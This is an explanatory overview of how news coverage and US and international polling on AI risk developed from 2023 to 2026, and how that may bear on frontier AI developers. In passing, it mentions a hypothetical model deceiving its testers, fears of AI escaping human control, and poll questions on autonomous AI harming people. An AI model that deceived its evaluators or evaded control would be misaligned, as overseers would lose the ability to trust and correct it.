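# AI safety in the media and public opinion, 2023–2026, and its effect on AI developers

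## How news, opinion and pressure on AI companies are connected

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Before 2023 it was mostly a matter for specialists. Since then newspapers, pollsters and election campaigns have taken it up, and the companies that build the most capable systems are watched far more closely than they were when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It is harder to tell whether this attention has changed how those companies behave, because any effect of news coverage on a company's rules passes through several groups of people first.

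The companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the chatbot Claude), Google DeepMind and a few others. Their safety staff test models for dangerous behavior and help write the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. Some safety staff also make news by resigning and saying publicly why. Journalists decide which statements and events become stories. Campaign groups try to influence both journalists and lawmakers; Encode, an American group, is active on frontier AI bills in state legislatures. Pollsters measure public opinion, and their results also become news. In the United States, state legislators moved first, considering more than 150 bills on AI and algorithmic tools between 2019 and 2022 while Congress was gridlocked,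 according to *How new issues become polarized* (2026).

### The chain of influence

The usual account of public influence on AI companies has five steps, and each link between them needs its own evidence. First, something happens or somebody issues a warning. News outlets report it. Readers and viewers then change their minds about AI, or care more about the opinion they already had. Their concern leads to pressure on a company, either through law or directly from customers, employees, investors or people who sue. Finally, the company changes its policy.

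An event counts as the cause of news coverage only if coverage rises after it by more than it would have risen anyway. AI companies release products so often that a busy month of AI stories may have little to do with a warning about AI issued that month.

Testing whether news changes opinion requires comparing the later opinions of people who saw the coverage with those of similar people who did not. A poll showing that worried people read more AI news cannot settle this, since the worry may have come first. On other subjects, there is good evidence that news affects what people say in public. *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) showed that exposure to news causes Americans to take public stands and join national policy conversations more often. This does not show that news changes their opinions, because people can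 speak up without having changed their minds.

Pressure requires somebody to act, as when a legislator switches a vote, a customer cancels or an engineer quits. A poll result is at most a reason to expect such acts. To establish the last link, between pressure and company behavior, the company must do something after the pressure that it had not already planned, preferably something that requires extra money or time. The most useful comparison is with a rival that did not face the pressure. This link is probably the hardest to prove, because companies seldom admit to giving in and have their own reasons for some safety measures (a model that misbehaves is hard to sell).

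Ministers can also react directly to an alarming idea, without waiting for voters to rank AI among their concerns. Cheung (2025) found in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that the British government shifted its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity.

### Frames, agenda setting and focusing events

A frame is the angle from which a story presents the facts. In the standard definition, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a single text need not do all four. Suppose a developer reports that its new model deceived the people testing it. One newspaper might treat the report as an early sign that humans are losing control of AI, and quote someone who wants training to stop. Another might treat it as proof that the tests work. Readers of the two stories would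 come away with different ideas of the problem and its remedy, even though the facts were the same.

To show how much framing can matter, Entman retold an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the certain option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it over a gamble, compared with 22 percent when the same option was worded as "400 people will die". Entman also cautioned that a frame found in a text does not necessarily influence anyone, because readers bring their own mental categories to it. That caution applies to every count of AI headlines.

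Agenda setting is the news media's influence on which issues people think about, rather than on what they think of them. McCombs and Shaw first measured it in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 uncommitted registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems the government should concentrate on. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and television news programs that served the town. The weight the news gave the main issues and the weight voters gave them correlated at +.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

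McCombs and Shaw also tested a rival explanation, that voters notice mainly the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their preferred party. But McCombs and Shaw cautioned that correlations do not prove agenda setting. They had compared one town's voters with the news at a single moment, and editors may have been following the same public concerns that the voters reported. In the case of AI, agenda setting would mean that after a month of front-page stories, more people name AI when a pollster asks about the country's main problems, while the share who consider it dangerous stays the same.

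A focusing event is a sudden, widely reported event that draws attention to a problem and gives advocates an opening. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later defined it strictly enough to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes Birkland's criteria: the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and the public and policy makers learn of it at virtually the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, a classic case, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

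The release of ChatGPT is the usual AI example of a focusing event, though it fits only in part. Everyone learned of it at once, but nobody could point to a community that it had damaged. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), the policy analyst Anton Leicht recounted how organizations concerned with frontier AI saw the release as an opportunity and worked hard to use it. Two years after the release, he judged that the opportunity had been too small for their ambitions. Focusing events often disappoint in this way. DeLeo and colleagues noted that school shootings attract attention but seldom lead to policy change, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own versions of the problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, likewise found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. According to IAPP's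 *AI risks are here* (2026), the privacy strategist Simon MacDougall said at a 2026 conference in Dublin that the biggest event is not always the one that produces new regulation.

DeLeo and colleagues argued that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it built up over time and experts had expected something like it. If job losses from AI come gradually, they would also reach the public slowly, as statistics accumulate.

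### Why politicians can ignore a majority

Salience is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues. Someone may sincerely want strict rules for AI and still never think about AI when voting.

Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, set out the standard model of how this works. On each issue there is some distance between what a voter wants and what a candidate offers. The voter multiplies each distance by a weight, which is the salience of that issue, and adds up the results; the weights sum to 1. The candidate with the lower total is the more attractive:

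dissatisfaction = (weight of issue 1 × distance on issue 1) + (weight of issue 2 × distance on issue 2) + …

In an invented example, a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.98 and AI a weight of 0.02, and measures distance from each candidate on a scale from 0 to 10. Candidate A agrees with the voter completely about AI and is 3 points away on the economy, for a weighted total of 2.94. Candidate B is 10 points away on AI and 2 on the economy, for a total of 2.16. The voter chooses B because B's total is lower, despite their complete disagreement about AI. Even if 80 percent of the electorate were like this voter, B would lose nothing by ignoring their views on AI. If the weight of AI rises to 0.20 and that of the economy falls to 0.80, A's total becomes 2.4 and B's 3.6, so the voter switches to A without having changed their opinion of AI.

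Companies gain from the low weight voters give the issue. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in a 2011 book that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", a line that Morgan and Ibsen quote in *Quiet Politics and the power of business* to summarize his argument. When most voters are indifferent, committees of experts, many of them from the industry, settle the rules, and few outsiders object. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper argued that voters sway governments only when governments think voters are watching. News coverage lets people with less money create that impression, but Culpepper doubted that it works as well once people no longer get the same news.

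High salience does not guarantee a result, as the school shootings show. It is also hard to measure. Pollsters often ask people to name the "most important problem" facing the country, but Wlezien pointed out that the answers combine how much people care about an issue with how badly it is going. The answers also depend on what other problems the country has, so Americans could care more about AI every year and still name it less often if a recession seemed more urgent.

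A few hundred employees with rare skills, or one large customer, may put significant pressure directly on a developer even when the general public has hardly noticed the issue. For these groups too, caring strongly about the issue matters more than agreeing with a statement in a poll.

### Influence in the other direction

Companies also have some influence over the news. Culpepper observed that journalists value businesspeople for their expertise and for a good quotation, which gives business some power over how the press presents an issue. Frontier developers have unusual power of this kind because they hold the test results for their own models, and reporters often have no other source. Entman thought that reporters who lack a clear idea of framing frequently let the most skillful sources impose their frames on the news, even while following the rules of objective reporting.

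The developers also campaign openly. In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page industrial policy that called for new taxes and a wider social safety net. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) described it as part of a larger effort by AI companies to persuade officials and the public that AI would be a force for good. Such a document is company policy, lobbying and a news story at once, so when opinion later moves toward the company's position, working out who influenced whom takes some care.

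News also follows opinion and government. Wlezien and Soroka (2024), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, examined US spending on defense, welfare and health from 1980 to 2018. For each year, they had the budget decisions, a survey question on whether the government spent too little or too much, and a measure of coverage, which was the number of sentences in 17 newspapers that mentioned spending going up minus the number that mentioned it going down. They then tested whether each of the three predicted later values of the others. Public preferences in one year predicted coverage in the next. Evidence that coverage moved preferences or budgets was weaker in that test and not statistically significant.

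When Wlezien and Soroka split each year of coverage in half to follow the budget calendar more closely, they found signs of influence in both directions. Coverage late in the year now predicted the public's preferences the next year, and coverage early in the year predicted that year's budget almost as strongly as public opinion did (standardized effects of 0.23 and 0.24). Later coverage also reflected budget decisions. But the effects of coverage disappeared in some versions of the analysis, while the evidence that coverage reflects opinion held up better, so they concluded that the media mostly reflect public opinion.

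It is unclear how far this result applies to AI. Americans have long had views on defense and health, and governments have long had budgets for them. In early 2023 there was little AI policy for newspapers to reflect and little settled opinion, so news coverage may have had more influence on what the public thought. Wlezien and Soroka acknowledged that coverage presumably matters more in some fields they did not study. Their result is still a good reason to doubt any argument that the public came to believe something just because newspapers covered it.

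### The four frames in AI coverage

Much of the argument over AI is about whether to slow its development or speed it up. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) identified this as one of three central debates, drawing on newspaper articles, social media posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. In *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024) sorted the debate over AI into four narratives, which are a good list of the frames that recur in the news.

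The existential-risk frame is based on the possibility that AI systems will escape human control and cause human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In June 2023, Time magazine put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites the cover critically. People who worry about existential risk want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, accept outside oversight, and slow down or stop if they cannot show that a system is controllable. They want to act before there is proof of disaster because a permanent catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

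Accelerationists think delaying AI is more dangerous than developing it quickly. They expect AI to solve problems as large as disease and poverty, and they think the existential risk is zero or close to it. They conclude that developers should build and release quickly and resist rules that would slow them down. If they are right about the benefits, each year of delay also harms people, but news coverage can't show who those people are.

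The present-harms frame concerns damage that AI already does or is accused of doing, such as deepfake pornography, biased decisions and growing energy demand. Its supporters ask developers to fix their current products, obey existing laws and take responsibility for the harm they cause. Many of them think talk of extinction distracts from these problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested and rejected that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Not all supporters dismiss long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, says it takes them seriously, though it complains in the same statement that superintelligence gets outsized attention.

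The last frame is balance, which has two versions. For Gilardi and colleagues, it meant that developers and governments should address existential and immediate risks together, since measures against one may help against the other. In everyday journalism, it more often means weighing risks against benefits. JRF, a British social-policy charity, called for this second kind of balance in *AI and the power of narratives*. On this view, developers should continue developing AI, with safeguards proportionate to the danger and the gains widely shared. Balance is the easiest frame to agree with, but it gives companies the vaguest guidance because it leaves open what they should give up when safety and speed conflict.

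These competing frames can influence policy as well as readers. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compared manifestos from the first three camps, warned that such stories can narrow the range of policies that governments consider. The frames also vary by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found more caution in North American coverage than in English-language news from China, India and the Middle East.

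### From ChatGPT to the midterms

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the first half of 2023, Anthropic released Claude, and researchers and executives signed open letters about the dangers of AI. In November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, existential risk dominated the agenda, and Vice President Kamala Harris offered a counterpoint in a speech on the sidelines. Government safety institutes from several countries met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. According to the American Action Forum, Congress passed no major AI legislation in 2025, while the Trump administration used executive actions to promote AI as a matter of national competitiveness. The next year began with a push for preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject.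 Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* traced this push to an executive order associated with the White House adviser David Sacks. The EU amended parts of its AI Act and kept the rest. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. Americans voted in the midterm elections on November 3.

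## What polls show about AI risk and benefit

About half of American adults feel more concerned than excited about AI, and that share has hardly changed since 2023. The changes in 2026 were mostly in who worried, what they worried about and how much AI mattered to them compared with other political issues.

The most useful trend comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization. Once a year it asks adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew recruited the members of its survey panel at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses. That makes each survey a probability sample: chance decides who receives an invitation, so statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to stray from the views of the whole population. Pew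 Research Center (2026) listed the results since 2021:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between the second survey and the third, when the middle group shrank by ten points and the excited group by five. Pew conducted its December 2022 interviews within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In the months that followed, chatbots first came into mass use and the open letters about the dangers of AI were published. It is impossible to tell from a yearly question which of these developments people were reacting to.

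A change in the wording of Pew's question cannot account for the jump in concern in 2023. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that such programs learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures, which might have made AI sound less threatening. But Pew had dropped the explanation by December 2022 and still found only 38 percent concerned.

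### Which changes are larger than chance

The last two rows of the table show how easily a small change can mislead. Concern went from 50 percent in 2025 to 52 percent in 2026. Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed 5,023 adults for the first of these surveys, and Pew interviewed 3,488 for the second. Two random samples would rarely give identical results even if nobody had changed their mind. With simple random sampling, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between the two percentages is

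1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 5,023 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 3,488) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. A rise of 2 points is smaller than that, so chance alone could have produced it.

The true margin is a little wider, because Pew weights the answers to match the adult population, which adds uncertainty. Pew put the margin of the 2026 survey at 1.8 points. The 2025 survey's margin can be estimated at 1.6 points, the figure Pew Research Center (2026) gave for a February 2026 survey of about the same size (5,119 adults). Combining the two as √(1.6² + 1.8²) gives a better estimate of the margin for the difference, about 2.4 points.

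The rise from 37 to 52 percent easily passes the same test. Suppose the 2021 survey had a margin of 4 points, much worse than Pew normally achieves. The margin for the difference would then be 4.4 points, and the rise was 15. (None of this arithmetic covers errors from wording, or from the kinds of people who refuse to take surveys.)

### What turned more negative in 2026

In December 2026 Pew published another survey, conducted from October 12 to 18 among 5,273 adults. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported that more people worried AI was moving too fast. The shares expecting AI to have a negative effect on the environment and on K-12 education over the next 20 years also rose sharply. Young adults drove both increases.

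These questions differ from the yearly one, which explains how Pew could report steady opinion in June and souring opinion in December. A person who was already "more concerned than excited" in 2023 cannot show greater concern on a three-answer question, but can still come to expect damage in more areas. Bonk (2026), in *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds*, reported for the technology site Engadget that people were also especially wary of AI's effect on the news and on human relationships. All of these concerns fit the present-harms frame, or come close to it, and have little to do with extinction.

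In 2025, 72 percent of Americans were already at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, according to *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago. Forty-five percent of college graduates were very concerned, compared with 25 percent of people who had not finished high school.

### Young adults and Democrats

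Pew's national figure has stayed flat since 2023 because opposite changes among age groups offset each other. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, the first majority in that age group. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 percent to 47 percent. The other two age groups moved by three points or less. Changes of a few points in one age group mean little because Pew interviews far fewer people in each group than in the whole country, but a change of 12 or 13 points is large.

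Concern about jobs is the most likely reason for the change among young adults. In 2024, 61 percent of adults under 30 told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. By 2026 the share had risen to 73 percent, and they were as pessimistic as people in mid-career. Among all adults, it rose from 64 to 71 percent.

Young adults are also the heaviest users. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*, drawing on Pew's February 2026 survey, reported that 66 percent of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and older. Yet 48 percent of the under-30s expected AI to harm society, more than in any other age group. This is odd because individuals who use AI more tend to be more hopeful about it. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the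 progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that frequent users were more often hopeful than anxious (40 percent against 26), while people who rarely or never used AI were far more often anxious than hopeful (58 percent against 11). Perhaps young people find AI useful but fear its effect on the job market they are about to enter. The young people who avoid AI may also be unusually hostile to it.

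Party differences are newer. In 2025 the Chicago institute found no large partisan divide over whether AI would do more to hurt or help society, though Democrats were somewhat more pessimistic. By June 2026, Democrats had become the more worried party in Pew's yearly survey, with 56 percent more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 49 percent of Republicans. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reported that Democrats had also become the party with less confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI.

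Democrats probably support regulation more than Republicans do because a Republican president now runs the government and favors rapid development, and voters often judge a policy by who is carrying it out. But most Republicans also want more regulation of AI. In Navigator's October poll, 61 percent of Republicans did, compared with 56 percent of independents and 74 percent of Democrats. A politician who opposes all regulation of AI is at odds with the stated views of most voters in either party.

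### Two other trends

Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Its results differ from Pew's. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in May 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved for two years, then fell from 31 to 27 percent, which is still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

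For the country as a whole, Gallup's "more harm" share returned to its 2023 level in 2026, but among adults under 30 it reached a new high. The share in that younger group fell from 30 percent in 2023 to 27 percent, then rose to 36 and finally 47 percent. Like Pew, Gallup found anxiety about jobs, with 79 percent of all adults expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025.

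It isn't clear why Pew's results stayed flat while Gallup's dipped. Pew asks how people feel about AI, whereas Gallup asks for a judgment, and someone might still feel uneasy about AI while accepting that it has done less damage than they feared.

The third series is shorter and shows a steeper rise. The Quinnipiac University Poll first asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and repeated the question in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent now expected more harm than good, 11 points higher than in April 2025. Americans were more negative than positive throughout all three series. The trends differ, however, so anyone who wants to show that a particular event changed opinion can find a series that supports the claim.

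### How the choice of answers changes the result

Gallup and Quinnipiac asked about harm and good within two months of each other in 2026, and Gallup's "more harm" figure was 16 points lower. Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, but most of the gap probably comes from the answers on offer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared recent surveys to see what difference their wording made. He used only probability samples that reported their full questions. Three of them are enough to show the problem:

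| Survey in 2026 | What it asked | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June, 3,488 adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May, 3,270 adults | Harm and good to society | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Bloomberg Government on Quinnipiac, March, 1,397 adults | Harm and good in day-to-day life | 55% | none | 34% |

People tend to choose a middle answer when a poll offers one. Without it, many of them say AI does more harm, but many also say it does more good, so the share of optimists in Quinnipiac's poll was almost four times as large as in the other two. "Most Americans think AI does more harm than good" and "most Americans think AI does as much good as harm" are each an accurate report of a respectable poll. Roser's conclusion holds with or without a middle answer, since the negative answer was more common than the positive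 one in every survey he examined. Strong opinions were also mostly negative in an October 2026 Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, in which 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good.

An "unsure" option has a similar effect. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 63 percent said "too quickly" in February 2026, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow and 16 percent were not sure. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, almost everyone chose one of the three substantive answers: 64 percent said too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. People without a firm view seem to choose "about right" or "too slow" when they aren't offered an "unsure" option.

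Answers to policy questions depend even more on how the question is asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause on developing it until safety is proven. In September 2026, Quinnipiac offered four choices about what AI companies should do. Only 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The two pauses are nearly the same policy, and a year of alarming news should, if anything, have raised support for it. Support was lower in the Quinnipiac poll because people who want some restraint on AI could choose a slowdown, but they will support a pause when the question offers no other restraint.

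Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI that would manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. These were the only two options, though a voter could reasonably want both, and "careful" is an easy word to agree with. Still, few voters chose rapid advancement even though the question included the best argument for it, competition with China.

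Campaign groups sometimes write leading questions. Demand Progress, an American advocacy group, asked 2,000 adults whether people might soon use AI in dangerous ways, and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples without listing any benefits (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). Sixty-three percent said yes. In the same poll, 76 percent agreed that companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. The public may well hold that view, since similar majorities appear elsewhere, but this poll is weak evidence for it.

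How pollsters recruit respondents also affects the results. Many surveys use an opt-in panel, whose members volunteered to take polls, often for small rewards. The theory behind the margin of error does not apply to these panels because their members were not chosen at random. In an extreme example Roser gave from another subject, an opt-in poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3 percent agreed when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. Errors of this size mostly affect estimates of rare opinions, since a few careless or dishonest respondents can make a rare view look fairly common but can hardly produce a false majority.

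Opt-in polls on AI give roughly the same picture as the better ones. *New Polling*, released in January 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, surveyed voters in states with competitive Senate races. It found 55 percent more concerned about AI's risks and 19 percent more excited about its growth. The concerned share is close to Pew's, but the excited share is double Pew's. The two polls surveyed different people and used different wording, so the gap shouldn't be attributed entirely to the opt-in panel.

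### The polls of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning about human extinction. His resignation prompted new polling, and four national polls appeared within a month.

CBS News published the first poll on September 18 in *Will AI harm humans?*, which reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. YouGov polled its opt-in panel for the Economist from September 18 to 21. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

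From September 24 to 28, AP-NORC then polled 2,140 adults from a probability panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans held this view. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Somewhat fewer than half said so of competing with China.

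Quinnipiac's poll, published on September 30, contained the question closest to Coxon's warning: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. Roser took the combined 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but "could potentially" covers even small risks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sensibly be somewhat concerned. The 38 percent who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously.

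Quinnipiac also asked whether respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose misuse by people, and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. Loss of control, the dominant concern in the existential-risk frame, is therefore the lesser worry for most of the public, though a third is a large share for an idea that was science fiction not long ago.

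The largest majority on any specific policy was in a Quinnipiac poll, where 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. The result is more convincing because the question included a drawback, slower development, though it left out others, such as higher prices or a Chinese lead in AI.

It is hard to say whether any of this was new in September, since the survival question had no earlier figure. The best test is the question about daily life, which Quinnipiac had already asked in March, before the resignation. The "more harm" share was 55 percent in that poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 53 percent in September. If the warnings had made Americans think worse of AI in general, that share should have gone up.

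The evidence is mixed on whether concern about the pace of AI development rose. The AP-NORC figure of 64 percent in September is almost the same as Pew's 63 percent in February, and lower than the 71 percent that YouGov found in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). However, the three pollsters asked different questions, and differences between the polls could easily hide a rise. Pew's October survey showed more people worried about the pace. That comparison deserves more weight because it comes from a single pollster, but by October the public had also been through several weeks of an election campaign.

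### Expected benefits and trust

Most Americans who fear AI also want something from it. When Navigator asked people to choose the two things about AI that made them most hopeful, 50 percent picked its impact on health and science, and 36 percent picked the economy. A CBS News poll found both optimism about scientific advances and fear of AI acting on its own.

People are less hopeful about AI in a visit to the doctor than about AI finding cures. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) asked 3,488 adults about specific uses. Respondents were generally open to AI handling translation and administrative work if a human reviewed it, and least open to AI deciding insurance claims. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with using AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as were comfortable. Respondents were split on whether AI would make patients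 healthier, and about half expected it to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors. Young adults had grown more pessimistic since 2022 about AI's effect on patients' health, as they had about most things to do with AI.

In Navigator's matching question about fears, the most common choice, at 44 percent, was "safety and security". That category combined cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity, so it is hard to tell how many respondents feared extinction. Economic damage and social damage, such as fake content and dependence on AI, each drew 35 percent.

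Experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public. When Pew polled both groups in 2024, 56 percent of AI experts expected the technology to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) compares these figures with newer ones. By February 2026, growing use had not made people more optimistic about AI's effect on society, as about half of adults used chatbots but only 16 percent expected the effect to be positive.

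It had not made them trust AI companies or the government, either. In that February survey, 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or none in the government to regulate it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Navigator asked respondents to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent the AI companies. Most of the public therefore starts out doubting developers that promise to regulate themselves, and has much the same doubts about a government that promises to regulate them.

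### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. In 2025, Pew asked its yearly question about AI in 25 countries. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 percent in South Korea and a median of 34 percent across all the countries. People across the 25 countries also tended to trust the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China.

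The contrast with China is even greater. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But Ipsos polls people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population. Some may also be reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes.

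A broader study suggests that American opinion may be less typical than it seems. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 country samples whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted respondents into eleven groups by values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The share who judged AI good for humanity ranged from 49.1 percent in the least favorable group to 62.2 percent in the most favorable.

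Optimism about science and technology in general best predicted a favorable answer and was among the leading predictors in every country sample. Trust, education and openness also mattered, but in combinations that varied by country. The most favorable group of countries was religious and traditional, and its people were not especially optimistic about science. Flanders and Nungsari measured associations at a single point in time, so they could not determine what would change people's minds. Their results suggest that a message about AI risk that works in the United States may fail elsewhere, because people in other countries have different expectations of what technology does for them.

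### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

These attitudes would have little effect on politicians if voters gave AI no weight, but a growing share of Americans consider it a priority. In December 2025, Navigator asked Americans to select the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and 7 percent included AI. The share had reached 11 percent by August 2026, 16 percent by September and 21 percent by early October, the largest growth of any issue on the list.

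Over the same ten months, the salience of AI tripled, while the share wanting more regulation of it rose from 60 to 66 percent. This is roughly what agenda setting would look like, with people thinking about AI more often but not very differently. It also fits the Quinnipiac result, where expectations of harm stayed level through September. About two-thirds of the increase in salience came after August, so Coxon's warning and the coverage of it may have contributed. But candidates were arguing over data centers at the time, and monthly polls cannot separate the two effects.

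Even after tripling, AI was far from the top. The cost of living was among the five priorities named by 61 percent of people, jobs and the economy by 44 percent, and healthcare by 41 percent. AI had risen to the same level as crime and taxes. Counting everyone who names AI among five priorities is also a generous measure of its importance to voters, since someone who ranks it fifth will seldom choose a candidate because of it.

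AI may rank low partly because people expect it to hurt others more than themselves. In April 2025 Quinnipiac found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but that workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and 37 percent expected one on themselves. If layoffs affected more voters or people they know, AI could rise quickly in the ranking, although some of those voters would probably name jobs as their main concern.

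Voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent approved of how President Trump was handling AI, but the Democrats had little advantage on the issue: 23 percent trusted them more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

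## How newsrooms select and frame AI stories

Worldwide, news coverage of AI has been positive more often than negative, although the negative share more than doubled in early 2026. North American newspapers have been more cautious than those elsewhere, and human extinction has been a minor subject in every region researchers have examined. These findings come from content analyses, in which people or language models classify large numbers of articles by tone, subject or sources quoted.

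### From announcement to headline

Product launches, research papers, lawsuits and company blog posts give AI reporters far more material than any outlet can use. An item is more likely to become a story if it is new, involves somebody famous or is the subject of a dispute. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) treated newness as one of four basic categories for analyzing how the news frames a technology.

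Companies can give newsrooms something new to report whenever they like. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60 percent of articles about AI focused on an industry product, initiative or announcement.

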